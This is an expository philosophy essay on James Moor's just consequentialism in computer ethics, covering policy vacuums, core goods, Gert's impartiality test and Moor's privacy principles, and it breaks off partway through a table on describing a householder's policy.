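# James Moor's just consequentialism and the decisions he reserved for humans

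## Moor's two questions and the dispute between consequences and rights

James H. Moor (1942–2024) was an American philosopher and one of the founders of computer ethics, the study of how computers affect society and how people ought to use them. He trained in mathematics and in the history and philosophy of science, and joined Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1972, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. He published answers to two related questions about computers, twenty years apart.

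Moor asked the earlier question in the title of his 1979 article, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He answered that people may let computers make almost any decision that computers demonstrably make well, provided this serves human goals, but should never let computers choose the basic goals. His later question was how to tell a good policy for computing from a bad one. In *Just consequentialism and computing* (1999), he answered that a policy must first be just, and that people may then choose among just policies by considering their benefits and harms. He called this view just consequentialism.

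Moor asked who or what should make a decision, and by what standard a rule should be judged. The two questions are connected because letting a machine make a class of decisions is itself a policy that somebody has to justify. Moor made this connection in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), where he discussed the military's use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Computers make mistakes, and officers may have no time to check the results, but deciding without computers may be even more dangerous. He asked what our policy should be about trusting calculations too complex for any human to inspect.

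### Results, rights and duties

The name "just consequentialism" joins two traditions that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Consequentialism is the view that morality ultimately depends on results. The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) notes that a consequentialist can apply this standard to acts, rules or whole social institutions; Moor applies it to policies. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) describes the view as a ranking of possibilities from a neutral perspective. The best-known kind is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed in its classical form. Utilitarians measure results by the total happiness or wellbeing of everyone affected.

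Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they violate a right or break a duty, and that somewhat better results do not make them right.

Utilitarians and deontologists can disagree about whether to repay a debt. Suppose a woman borrows fifty dollars from a well-off colleague and promises to return the money on Friday. By Friday the colleague has forgotten the loan, and a local food bank is short of cash. A utilitarian thinks she should give the money to the food bank, which would feed people with it, because the colleague would hardly miss it. The exception is if breaking the promise does some further damage (the colleague might remember, and stop trusting her). A deontologist thinks she should repay the colleague, because her promise gave the colleague a claim on the money that holds even if someone else could make better use of it.

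The two may still agree on what she should do if the further damage is large enough, but they would disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people. The promise itself counts only through those effects.

People's ordinary moral judgments do not consistently follow either tradition. In 1976 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published a pair of cases, retold in the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Theory*. In one, a surgeon could save his dying patients by cutting up one healthy person for the organs. Most people think he must not, which is hard to explain if only the number of lives matters. In the other, the driver of a trolley with failed brakes could steer away from five people on the track ahead onto a side track, where he would kill one. Most people think he may,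 which is hard to explain if all killing is forbidden.

### Policy vacuums

People mostly get by without settling this dispute, because law and custom already cover the situations they meet. Moor thought computing was different because it keeps creating situations that law and custom do not cover. In the 1985 essay he called such a gap a policy vacuum. A new technical capability gives people a new choice, and the rules for it either don't exist or seem inadequate.

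He traced these vacuums to a property he called logical malleability. Engineers can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. No one can list all such activities in advance, so on Moor's account new vacuums will keep appearing as long as people keep finding new uses for computers.

In one example, he wrote that American television networks had used computers at the most recent presidential election to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question had changed from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is, and whether it is acceptable for some people to know the outcome before they vote. By contrast, a burglar who steals computers from an office creates no policy vacuum, because the law of theft applies whatever he takes.

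A second gap, which Moor called a conceptual vacuum, often lies behind the first. People cannot write a sensible rule because they do not yet know how to think about the thing they want to regulate. Lawmakers who set out to protect computer programs, for instance, had to ask whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, a process, which patents protect, or an algorithm that nobody can own. *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998) gives a more everyday example, whether a supervisor may read a subordinate's e-mail. The supervisor is looking through the firm's own files if workplace e-mail is like correspondence on company stationery, but eavesdropping if it is like a private telephone call. Moor therefore denied that mechanically applying an ethical theory would usually produce the right policy, since people also have to work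 out how to understand what they are regulating.

In the 1999 paper, Moor used "policy" more broadly than in everyday speech, to mean any rule of conduct, from a formal law to an unspoken guideline. "Don't steal computer chips" is a policy, and so is "Turn off your computer when you are finished", though the second has little moral weight. Other people's policies are useful to know even when we had no say in them. If a restaurant records the phone number of everyone who calls, a caller who knows this and dislikes it can block their number or eat somewhere else.

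Moor judged policies rather than single acts because he thought every act can be seen as an instance of a policy, a rule that people may, must or must not do a certain kind of thing in a certain kind of situation. On Moor's view, the supervisor who opens one message is acting on a rule that supervisors may read such messages in such circumstances, and she has to defend that rule even if she thinks she is making a single decision about one employee. He thought that seeing conduct this way makes people reflect more carefully and take more responsibility for what they do.

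A single act falls under many rules. The supervisor might be following "supervisors may read any mail", "supervisors may read mail when they suspect fraud", or a rule so narrow that it fits only her. The verdict may well depend on which of these she has to defend, so judging policies instead of acts is little help until somebody says how to describe the act. In 1999 Moor adapted a procedure for this from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert.

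Moor's word "policy" also implies a rule that is binding but not absolute. Someone may depart from a policy, but only with a justification. If the woman with the fifty dollars thought in these terms, she would not work out the best use of the money every Friday, but she might rightly pay late if she needed the cash to get an injured child to a hospital.

### An inconsistent pile of principles

Filling a policy vacuum requires a standard for choosing between possible rules, and Moor did not think philosophers had supplied a usable one. In the 1999 paper, he complained that they often present consequentialism and deontology as hopelessly incompatible, and that some seem to enjoy the quarrel. Many onlookers conclude that ethical theory is not worth much. Applied ethicists, who need practical guidance, analyze each problem ad hoc and pick their solutions from what Moor called "an inconsistent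 pile of principles".

Brey (2000) gives examples of these theories, although he was describing the practice of computer ethics, not criticizing it. An ethicist deciding how much protection software developers should have against copying may turn to a consequentialist theory of property or to a natural-law theory, on which ownership does not depend on good results. The same ethicist may turn to the political philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice to decide what governments should do to help citizens get access to computers.

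Each of these arguments might be sound alone, but they can conflict. Suppose that free copying of some program would do a great deal of good for people who cannot pay for it. An ethicist who has defended developers by natural right in one case and argued from results in another has no settled answer. She can use several principles if they are ranked, but without a ranking she can choose whichever one supports the answer she already favored, and then it does not really justify that answer.

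Moor wanted a theory that drew on the strengths of both traditions. He compared the dispute to the old story of observers who each examine a different part of an elephant and describe the animal in wildly different ways. A single overall description of the elephant would make sense of all of theirs, and Moor thought that moral philosophers should look for a similar account of ethics. He claimed only to have taken a few steps in that direction.

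The comparison makes unifying the two theories look easier than it is. The observers in the story are all partly right, and none of them has to take back what he felt. But a strict consequentialist says that *only* results matter in the end, and a deontologist denies it, so they cannot both be right. A unifying theory therefore has to drop the "only", as Moor did. He kept the idea that policies need judging by their benefits and harms, but rejected the idea that large enough benefits can justify any policy. A strict consequentialist might see this as a defeat rather than a unification.

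### From 1979 to 1999

Moor reached the two-stage theory late, and readers who start with his 1999 paper may mistakenly read the theory into his earlier ones.

In his 1979 article, Moor asked whether letting a computer decide in a particular situation would better promote our values and accomplish our goals. The article has no separate test of justice. Moor was wary of general rules about when computers should decide, because breaking such a rule can sometimes have far better consequences. He was still judging particular situations rather than policies.

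Moor's 1985 essay introduced his ideas about policies and policy vacuums. He also wrote there that ethical theory should contribute to computer ethics by helping people work out what kinds of things are good, what basic rights people have and what an impartial point of view is. His 1999 theory builds on goods, rights and impartiality, but in 1985 he only raised them as questions and did not say which should come first.

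The 1998 paper, which Moor first gave as a keynote address in Madrid in 1996, supplied much of the content. In it he argued against the view that the ethical problems of computing are nothing special, and against the view that they are insoluble because right and wrong depend on local custom. He answered the second view by arguing that nearly all human beings share certain core values, including life and happiness, and that anyone who takes up the ethical point of view must respect these values in other people too.

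He tested the idea on six policies that a web site might adopt toward its visitors. The site could plant a "time bomb" that destroys information on the visitor's hard disk. It could secretly remove information from the disk. It could leave a cookie there (a small record of the visitor's preferences) without saying so, or leave one and tell the visitor. It could leave no permanent information on the disk and take none from it. Or it could tell visitors about cookies and let them accept or refuse them. Moor called the first two policies clearly unacceptable. He thought it better to tell the visitor about a cookie than to leave one secretly, and he ranked the last policy above all the others, even the fifth, which does no harm, because it gives the visitor a choice. He allowed that people might rank some of the policies differently.

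In 1998 Moor therefore ruled out some policies, but he used the same standard, respect for other people's core values, to rule policies out and to rank them. Impartiality appears in the paper as one of several techniques for settling disagreements. Moor's main technique was to investigate a policy's actual consequences. Another was to imagine being an outsider whom the policy neither benefits nor harms, and to ask whether it is fair. He observed that selling defective software may be tempting but that nobody wants to buy it. A third technique was to argue by analogy.

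Moor makes the screen for unjust policies a separate first stage only in the 1999 paper. There he requires every computing policy to pass a test of impartiality before he chooses among the remaining policies by their good consequences. He also adapts the example of the dishonest seller, who is now a company that secretly installs defective chips in its products. In 1998 the thought that nobody would want to be the buyer was one aid to discussion among others, but in the 1999 paper a version of it is enough to reject the company's policy, however large the profits.

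## Core goods and the rights they mark

People need to know what counts as a harm before they can compare policies by their benefits and harms, or say that a policy wrongs somebody. In 1999 Moor listed life, happiness and autonomy as the core goods, and death, unhappiness and lack of autonomy as the core evils. He thought that all rational human beings put a high value on these goods, at least for themselves and the people they care about, even if they disagree about other things.

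Moor used "happiness" to mean only pleasure and the absence of pain. Other philosophers use the word for a life that goes well as a whole, which would include much of what he listed separately. In Moor's narrower sense, a patient whose doctor hides a bad diagnosis may be happier for it, but she lacks knowledge of her condition, and knowledge is a separate good on his list.

Moor used "autonomy" more broadly than its usual sense of running one's own life, to cover the things people need to carry out their projects, whatever those are. He named six of these goods of autonomy: ability, security, knowledge, freedom, opportunity and resources. Their initials spell ASK FOR, and he explained that they are just the goods we would ask for. A woman who wants to open a bakery, for example, has to be able to bake, be fairly sure that nobody will destroy the bakery, know what flour costs, be free to trade,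 find a shop to rent, and have money for an oven. Someone who wants to sail around the world needs quite different things, but they fall under the same six headings.

Rawls had a similar idea, primary goods. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives his later definition of them as "all-purpose means" for pursuing a person's own conception of the good, and notes that he carefully distinguished them from anything like utility. Moor's goods of autonomy serve much the same purpose, but Moor listed them beside happiness, which classical utilitarians treat as the end that everything else serves.

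Moor did not rank the core goods. He observed that some people give up happiness for knowledge, and some would rather die than live without freedom. The same person may also rank the goods differently at different times. People can therefore use the list to identify what to look for in judging a policy, but not to decide how much security, for example, is worth giving up for a given amount of freedom.

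### How the list changed

In 1997, Moor's *Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age* named seven "core values": life, happiness, freedom, knowledge, ability, resources and security. He compared them to the beams of a truss, which hold each other up, and denied that any one of them was the greatest good that the others serve. He listed the same seven in his 1998 paper. In 1999 he added opportunity and grouped it with five of the earlier values under the heading of autonomy.

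In 1999 Moor counted security as part of autonomy, which conflicts with an argument in his earlier privacy paper. There he imagined an electronic eavesdropper called Tom, who secretly searches your financial, medical and criminal records and films everything you do. Tom never uses what he learns or tells anyone, and you never find out. Moor said that you still have complete autonomy and lack only privacy, so privacy cannot be essential to autonomy. He thought that Tom nevertheless wrongs you by violating your security. But if security is part of autonomy, you do not have complete autonomy while Tom is watching, and the thought experiment no longer shows that privacy is not essential to autonomy.

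### Does everyone value these goods?

Moor argued that every rational person values the core goods for herself, and that evolution explains why. In his view, anyone who takes the ethical point of view extends this concern to other people, at least enough to try not to harm them. He concluded that the core goods mark fundamental human rights.

In 1997 Moor presented the starting point as an empirical claim about cultures. He argued that the members of even the most barbaric culture have to find food and raise their young, which takes some knowledge, ability, resources and security. A culture that abandoned the core values completely would not last.

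That is probably true, but it only shows that no surviving culture disregards these goods completely. Moor admitted that cultures almost never distribute them fairly. A society of slaveholders can last for centuries while valuing freedom only for the slaveholders. His 1999 claim that every rational *individual* values the core goods highly is stronger, because a group can survive with some members who care little for their own lives or comfort.

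Moor might answer that such people are not fully rational, since in 1998 he called having the core values a sign of rationality. But if indifference to one's own life is enough to make someone irrational, no evidence could count against his claim, so it is no longer empirical. It seems safer to say that nearly everyone wants some of each good, but that people differ over how much and in what form. This weaker claim still gives people from different cultures something to argue from, which was Moor's main reason for making the original claim.

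Moor was arguing against cultural relativists, who tie right and wrong to local custom. He thought their view gave no guidance about the web, where information may start in one country, pass through several others and appear on a screen in yet another. Choosing any one country's customs to govern that information seems arbitrary, and sometimes every country has the same policy vacuum.

Moor also accused relativists of what he called the Many/Any Fallacy, which is to conclude that any alternative is acceptable because many are. A travel agent can send a customer from Boston to Madrid by many good routes, but not through the center of the Earth or by way of the North Star. Similarly, he argued, many customs exist, but it does not follow that any custom could, because a culture has to meet certain needs to survive.

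Moor used privacy to explain how shared values can produce different customs. He did not think privacy was a core value, because he could easily imagine a small tribe flourishing without it. But everyone needs security, and in a large society full of strangers and computers, people come to want privacy as an "expression" of that value. Colleges can have good reasons for different privacy rules. A private college may keep its professors' salaries confidential to avoid squabbling, while a state college publishes them because taxpayers fund the salaries.

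Moor was right that "many" does not imply "any", but a careful relativist need not make that inference. She can agree that some customs would destroy a culture and still deny that there is any common standard for judging the customs that survive. Cultures with slavery survived for a long time, so Moor could not rule it out by pointing to what cultures need. He had to rely on the ethical point of view, from which slaves' freedom matters as well as their owners'.

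### From survival to respect for others

Moor wrote that people value the core goods "for good evolutionary reasons", since people who did not value them would not survive very long. This may explain why people value their lives, but it does not obviously show that they are right to do so. Evolution may also have made people suspicious of strangers, and few would say this justifies treating strangers badly.

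Fisher writes in *Virtues and Consequences* that modern philosophers have taught a sharp division between facts and values, which leaves no reason to expect morality to fit our natural desires. He contrasts this with the Greek philosophers' belief that people need morality to live a fulfilled life. Moor was closer to the Greeks. He suggested that life, happiness and autonomy together might not be far from what Aristotle meant by human flourishing. But Aristotle thought that flourishing required virtue, and a successful swindler could have everything on Moor's list without being virtuous.

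An evolutionary explanation can even make a value look less secure. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, revisits such arguments by the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. If natural selection would have given people a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is poor evidence for it. Crisp contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoistic ones, which depend on assumptions about evolution and personal identity. This is awkward for Moor, who started from people's concern for themselves and used evolution to explain it.

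I think Moor can accept most of this, because he did not claim that the core goods would be valuable whatever people were like. In 1998 he wrote that our values might be different if we were angels or creatures from another dimension. He needed evolution only to explain why people agree about these goods. They can argue from that agreement without first proving that the goods are valuable in themselves.

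The step from my own goods to other people's is harder. Moor wrote that even the most evil villain has the core values, and that accepting them is only a first step toward ethical judgments. He did not claim that valuing my life commits me to respecting yours. Someone might argue from consistency that if my pain is bad because of how it feels, and yours feels the same, then yours is bad too. But a selfish man can reply, without inconsistency, that he objects only to being in pain himself.

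Moor closed the gap by defining the ethical point of view as including concern for others. For someone who has taken up that point of view, the core goods are what she must be careful not to damage, but they give the selfish man no reason to take it up.

In *Can Cyberspace Be Just?*, Moor took up the selfish man's question of why anyone who can be invisible online should behave ethically. He retold Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Computers can hide people in a similar way. Moor hoped people would leave online groups that treated them unfairly and join fairer ones, since everyone wants at least their own rights respected. The risk of losing members gives a group a reason to be fair when its members can see what it is doing, but it does not give a hacker whom nobody can detect a reason to stop. Moor admitted he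 was not certain justice would be achieved.

Some philosophers doubt that people should always take an impartial point of view, even if they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bernard Williams's complaint that people who let morality guide them neglect other important things, such as personal integrity. This is a more serious problem for a theory that requires a mother to count every stranger's happiness equally with her child's than it is for Moor's. He asked her only to avoid harming strangers without justification, and left her free to care more about her child. But Williams would still have objected to Moor putting justice first when she can help her child only by acting unjustly.

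### Rights not to be harmed, and people without the web

A good is something worth having, and a right is a claim on other people, so I may value my health without anyone owing it to me. In 1999 Moor moved quickly from goods to rights, describing this as another way of making the same point. The move is reasonable if we have already accepted the ethical point of view, because if other people ought to try not to harm me, I have a claim against them not to be harmed.

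Moor said that the core goods mark fundamental rights "at least as negative human rights", which other people respect by leaving us alone. He left open whether they also mark positive rights, which are rights to receive something, such as schooling or medical care.

Even the negative rights cannot be absolute, because the list of goods is so broad. If a second bakery opens across the street and sells cheaper bread, the first baker loses resources. A man who turns down a marriage proposal may make someone very unhappy. Neither the second baker nor the man has violated anyone's rights in the ordinary sense. Moor treated the rights as placing a burden of justification on people who use computers to harm others.

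Negative rights do not seem to cover lack of internet access, one of the injustices that most worried Moor. In *Can Cyberspace Be Just?*, he argued that autonomy takes more than an absence of constraint, since being free to vote does people little good if they have no opportunity to cast a ballot. At the time, less than four percent of the world's population used the internet. Many of the rest lacked the equipment or telephone connections, and most web sites were in English. Moor considered lack of access a more serious problem for justice online than the power of companies and governments that tried to control the web, because people with access can always challenge improper power.

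Someone who has never had a computer cannot usually complain that anyone took the web away from her. If she has only negative rights, other people could respect them all and still leave her offline for life. Moor could have given her a positive right to access, but then he would have needed to say who must provide it and at what cost. Or he could have treated wider access as a benefit to consider when choosing among just policies, which would make it good to provide but not unjust to withhold. He did neither, yet he listed the lack of access among the threats to justice. He seems to have held a broader view of justice when he wrote about the web than his 1999 paper supports.

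### Weckert on autonomy and the environment

John Weckert (2025), in *Moor on Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, argued that people should question the core values. Weckert had earlier written with Moor about nanotechnology, and he presented his argument as an extension of Moor's work. In 2005 Moor had called for ethical review before, during and after a technology is developed. Weckert thought the early stages were a good time to ask what we need to live well, and whether autonomy is so important when it competes with other goods. He asked, for instance, which decisions we should let AI make for us, and how that would affect our responsibility for them.

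He also wanted the natural environment included. Farmers can use sprayers with cameras to treat individual weeds, so they need far less herbicide. This is good for the land, but it also helps keep large single-crop farms going, and these may damage wildlife. The equipment itself also causes harm. Weckert cited 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and reported that lithium mining was causing problems for Indigenous communities in Chile. He asked whether we are pushing such harm onto future generations for our own benefit.

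Moor's list can accommodate much of this. Polluted water shortens lives, and mining can take away a community's resources and security, so anyone who assessed the harms carefully would have to count both. Moor also left people free to decide that autonomy matters less than something else. Weckert raises a more basic objection when he asks whether we should see ourselves as part of nature, and the earth as more than a resource. In Moor's theory, the earth seems to matter only for what it does for human beings.

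Weckert's discussion of dairy farming raises a similar problem about animals. Farmers can improve cows' welfare by using sensors to monitor their health. If happiness is just pleasure and the absence of pain, cows can have it too, but Moor used the core goods to derive rights only for humans. He started with what rational humans value for themselves and those they care for, and he gave no argument for limiting that concern to other humans.

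### Why a flat ban on harm excludes too much

After setting out the core goods and the rights, Moor considered the principle "Nobody should be harmed." He thought it constrained consequentialism "perhaps too well". A flat ban on harm would forbid a court from taking away a thief's freedom by sending him to prison, and it would forbid a woman from badly hurting an attacker in self-defense.

Sometimes every option causes harm. Suppose a bank finds that a thief has broken into its customers' accounts. It can freeze the accounts, which leaves customers without money for the weekend, or keep them open while the thief goes on stealing. Both policies reduce somebody's resources or security, so a flat ban on causing such harm would rule out both.

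Forbidding only unjustified harm, which Moor did say ethical people must not inflict, requires a way to tell which harms are justified, and the core goods do not provide one. The attacker and the woman both value their lives and want to avoid pain, so each could appeal to the same rights. Adding up the goods on each side would bring back the consequentialism that rights were supposed to constrain, and two attackers might then count for more than one victim. Moor therefore considered the rules that permit harms rather than the harms themselves, and asked whether a rational, impartial person could accept a rule that allows everyone to cause that kind of harm.

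## The impartiality test

Moor took this question from Gert, who also taught at Dartmouth. In 1999 Moor gave Gert's theory only a few paragraphs and warned that he would not do it justice. Anyone who wants to apply the test needs more of the theory than that, especially Gert's account of what to include when describing a case.

### Gert's rules and their exceptions

Gert wanted to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use, as a linguist describes the grammar of people who speak well without having studied it. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he set out ten moral rules. Five forbid causing harms that every rational person avoids unless she has an adequate reason not to: do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, and do not deprive of pleasure. The other five are: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat,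 obey the law, and do your duty. A single lie or broken law may hurt nobody, but Gert thought that harm always follows when people generally ignore these five rules.

The harms on Gert's list are close to Moor's core evils and differ mainly in how they are grouped. Gert treated taking away someone's resources or opportunities as a way of depriving her of freedom, while Moor listed resources and opportunity alongside freedom as goods of autonomy.

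Gert allowed justified exceptions to every rule, as Moor did to policies. But people overlook facts and are lenient with themselves and their friends, so Gert described a two-step procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule.

The first step is to describe the violation using only its morally relevant features. Hallgarth (2003), in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, quotes Gert's definition of such a feature: if it changed, this could change whether some impartial rational person would publicly allow the violation. People find the features by answering ten questions:

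1. Which moral rule is the person breaking?
2. Which harms does the violation cause, avoid or prevent?
3. What are the relevant beliefs and desires of the person harmed?
4. Does one party have special duties toward the other?
5. Which goods does the violation bring about?
6. Does it prevent someone from breaking a moral rule?
7. Does it punish someone for breaking a moral rule?
8. Is there a morally better alternative?
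9. Does the person break the rule intentionally, or only knowingly?
10. Is the situation an emergency?

The fourth question distinguishes a mother who makes her teenage son stay home for a week from a stranger who does the same to him. The ninth distinguishes a torturer from a surgeon who removes a cancerous leg. The surgeon knows she is disabling her patient, but would avoid it if she could cure him another way.

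Gert counted two violations as the same kind if all ten answers were the same for both. A man who favors such a violation when his friend commits it against a stranger must also favor it when a stranger commits it against his friend.

The second step is to estimate and compare what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed and what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. Gert called this general permission "publicly allowing" the violation. He thought that someone who breaks a rule but would not publicly allow others to break it in the same circumstances is acting arrogantly.

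Gert asked about what everyone *knows* because knowledge of a permission changes how people behave. In Hallgarth's example, doctors with too few supplies for many injured people first treat those with the best chance of survival. The public can know that doctors do this in a disaster without behaving any differently. If doctors also passed over patients with poor prospects on ordinary days, and everyone knew it, sick people would become anxious about seeking care.

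### Moor's version and his three cases

Moor began with a policy, restated it as a more general kind of policy, and asked what the consequences would be if people publicly allowed it. He called this "analogous" to Gert's procedure, which began with somebody breaking a moral rule. His basic idea was that a person acts unjustly by following a kind of policy he would not let others follow.

Moor also simplified the procedure. He referred to morally relevant features without listing them, and he usually asked only whether a rational, impartial person could accept a permission, whereas Gert compared permitting with forbidding. The comparison is useful because nearly every permission carries some risk. Allowing people to drive leads to some deaths, and we can hardly judge whether that risk is acceptable without considering what life would be like if nobody could drive.

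In Moor's first case, a company knowingly and secretly installs defective computer chips in products it sells. He restated this as a policy that lets people make and deceptively sell resources that may significantly harm others. He argued that no rational person would accept it, because she would have to let everyone else do the same, which would put her at unacceptable risk. The company's own executives drive cars and go to hospitals that depend on chips made by other companies.

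Gert's questions lead to the same answer. The company deceives its customers, who would refuse the products if they knew, and the deception prevents no harm. The company could instead scrap the chips or tell buyers about them. Only the profit counts in favor of the deception. According to Hallgarth, Gert thought that bringing about goods normally justifies breaking a rule only for governments and a few others, such as parents and teachers, who have a duty to promote those goods.

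In the second case, a householder's policy is to monitor intruders electronically and report them to the police. This harms the intruder, who may well go to prison. But the intruder has also harmed the householder by invading her privacy and putting her at risk. Moor restated the policy as one that lets people harm others "within limits" when those others are "unjustly harming them". He thought that rational, impartial people could accept this because those who follow the policy endanger only people who have harmed them first.

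Moor used the third case to show how the test applies to exceptions. An airline's policy is to fly on time and let computers fly its planes, and its customers count on this. It then discovers a software bug that may endanger passengers. Moor thought the airline should ask human pilots to take over the planes already in the air and keep the rest on the ground until it fixes the bug. Some passengers will miss weddings and job interviews, but any rational, impartial person would allow the exception to avoid a significant risk of death. The airline can also announce the exception in advance as part of its policy.

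The word "significant" makes Moor's case easy because it describes a danger large enough that nobody would weigh it against a delay. If the bug might cause one crash in a billion flights, impartial people could disagree about whether to strand thousands of passengers because of it.

### The blindfold, the veil and the universal law

Someone can be impartial without being fair or even sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Gert's definition, by which a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, if she acts the same regardless of which members gain or lose. Hallgarth imagines a skating judge who changes her standards every time she hears a baby cry. She is a bad judge, but she is impartial because she does not care which skaters benefit. A company that sells defective chips to all its customers is likewise impartial among them.

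Gert therefore required more of *moral* impartiality. The group must include at least all moral agents (people we can hold responsible for their actions), and the person must not make exceptions to the moral rules for herself or her friends. The chip company fails this requirement because it exempts itself from a rule against dangerous deception that it needs other companies to follow.

Gert called his view of impartiality the blindfold of justice. Someone who wears the blindfold does not know who will benefit from her choice and who will suffer. According to McMaster University's course notes *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, she may use only beliefs that all moral agents share. She knows, for instance, that any moral agent can harm any other, that nobody wants to be harmed, and that everybody makes mistakes.

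This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* says Rawls asked us to imagine free and equal people who jointly agree on principles for their society without knowing anything about their own personal characteristics or social and historical circumstances. Moor pointed out an important difference: Gert let people wearing the blindfold weigh the same benefits and harms differently.

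Gert illustrated such differences with speed limits. Raising the limit from 100 to 130 kilometers an hour gives millions of drivers a small freedom and probably causes more deaths. Two people may disagree about whether the freedom is worth the deaths, even if neither knows who will die. Rawls's parties could not disagree in this way, because they do not know their own tastes. Gert's version fits better with the rest of Moor's theory, because Moor had declined to rank life, happiness and autonomy. It would be odd if people had to agree on a ranking as soon as they became impartial.

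The test also resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that you could will to be a universal law. Gert thought this principle and the Golden Rule were useful mainly because they persuade people to be impartial, but he found both often misleading. A thief could use the Golden Rule to argue that the judge should release him, since she would want to go free in his place. Kant's principle can mislead people who take it to be about what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Gert avoided this problem by asking what would happen if everyone knew they were allowed to do something, since most people might never do it. If everyone became a programmer, nobody would grow food, but it does no harm for everyone to know that they may become one.

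Kant also argued that if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so the liar's plan would defeat itself. The chip company's policy may be similarly self-defeating, because buyers who knew that sellers could hide dangerous defects would become suspicious of every product. But Moor rejected the policy because of the danger to buyers, and he would presumably have rejected it even if buyers remained gullible. He was therefore already considering consequences when he tested whether a policy was just, specifically the consequences of letting *everyone* follow that kind of policy, which may be much worse than those of one company following it.

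### Three possible verdicts

If impartial people can weigh harms differently, they will not all accept the same policies. Moor concluded that computing policies fall into three groups under the blindfold: those that all rational, impartial people regard as unjust, those they all regard as just, and those they disagree about. The chip company's policy belongs in the first group, because no reasonable weighting of profit against injury makes it acceptable to let everyone sell dangerous goods by deception. The airline's exception belongs in the second, because people value their lives more than punctuality. Impartial people disagree about a policy when their judgment depends on how they weigh the harms, as it does for speed limits.

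Gert classified violations similarly. According to Hallgarth, Gert called a violation unjustified if no informed, impartial person would publicly allow it, strongly justified if all such people would, and weakly justified if they would disagree. Hallgarth thinks all the interesting cases are in the last group.

Moor had already divided policies this way in 1998, before he made impartiality a separate stage. He thought people would readily reject a policy of selling software that the seller knows is likely to fail and kill someone, and easily accept a policy of building interfaces that disabled people can use. He expected them to argue about limits on free speech online, but observed that some of this argument concerns facts. If supporters of limits say that unrestricted speech makes a society unstable, researchers can look for evidence that it does.

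This raises a problem for the 1999 version. Gert specified people who are *informed* as well as rational and impartial, but Moor left out "informed" when he defined the three groups. Two impartial people may disagree about a new technology only because nobody knows yet what it will do. A year of experience could settle their dispute, but people may never agree on how much freedom is worth. Hallgarth quotes Gert as saying that in over ten years on a hospital ethics committee, almost every disagreement was about the facts of the case.

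Gert thought some disagreements would remain even when people agreed on the facts. People may rank harms differently, or disagree about whether morality protects animals and fetuses. They may hold unverifiable beliefs about human nature that lead them to predict differently how others would use a permission. They may also interpret a rule differently, such as whether withholding information counts as deceiving. *Gert on Unresolvable Moral Debates* (2007) argues that he gave up too early on some of these debates, including abortion, because considerations outside the moral system can favor one side. If so, a policy may belong in the disputed group only until somebody finds a better argument.

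Even so, Gert (1999), in *Common morality and computing*, held that common morality clearly answers some questions about computing, such as whether someone may illegally copy software for a friend. Where a real dispute remains and a society needs a rule, he thought people could reasonably vote on it. But a vote cannot make an unjust option just, because a majority can vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification.

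### The privacy principle of 1997

Moor had used much of this test two years earlier for a narrower purpose, in his work on privacy. Tavani (2025), in *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, argues that this work deserves more attention than it has received. Moor's privacy work is also useful for understanding the 1999 paper.

In *Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age*, Moor discussed a woman with a family history of breast cancer who wants to know whether she carries a gene for it. If the hospital puts the result in her ordinary medical record, her insurer may see it, and her children may later have trouble getting insurance or jobs. Moor suggested keeping the results of predictive tests in a separate file that fewer people can open. He proposed a Publicity Principle, under which the rules governing a private situation should be clear and known to the people they affect.

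He then imagined that new research, combined with a patient's results, shows that she must have passed on to her children a devastating disease that doctors can treat if they catch it early. Moor thought the hospital should tell her adult children as well as her, even though it had not agreed to this with her beforehand. He justified the disclosure with his Justification of Exceptions Principle, which allows someone to breach a private situation if and only if the disclosure will very probably cause far less harm than it prevents. The difference must be large enough that an impartial person would allow the breach in this case and in morally similar ones.

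The last step in the procedure is an Adjustment Principle. When special circumstances justify a change, the hospital must make it an explicit and public part of its rules, so that future patients know what doctors may disclose. The airline in the 1999 paper does much the same when it adds the exception for dangerous bugs to its announced policy.

The privacy principle already includes an impartial judge, similar cases and publicity, but Moor used it only to decide when someone may depart from a privacy rule. In 1999 he applied the test to computing policies of every kind, including those not yet adopted. The earlier principle is also more specific about harm. It requires a high likelihood that the harm prevented will be *much* greater than the harm caused, whereas in 1999 Moor left impartial people to decide how large the difference must be.

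Moor did not discuss how publicity could deter testing in the genetic case. Some patients may avoid the test if they know the hospital might contact their children, and then nobody will discover the disease. An impartial person would have to include those missed diagnoses among the effects of permitting disclosure. Disclosure may still be right, but the hospital cannot show this by counting only the children it warns.

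### How general should the description be?

A critic can object that Moor got the verdicts he wanted by choosing convenient descriptions. The householder's policy on intruders, like the supervisor's decision to read an employee's e-mail, can be described as following many different rules, and impartial people may accept some of these and reject others. The table gives three descriptions of the householder's policy, the second of which is Moor's.

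| Description of the policy | What else it would allow | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Householders may film anyone who enters their home uninvited and report them to the police. | Reporting a neighbor who ran in to put out a fire | Most people could accept it, with an exception for rescuers |
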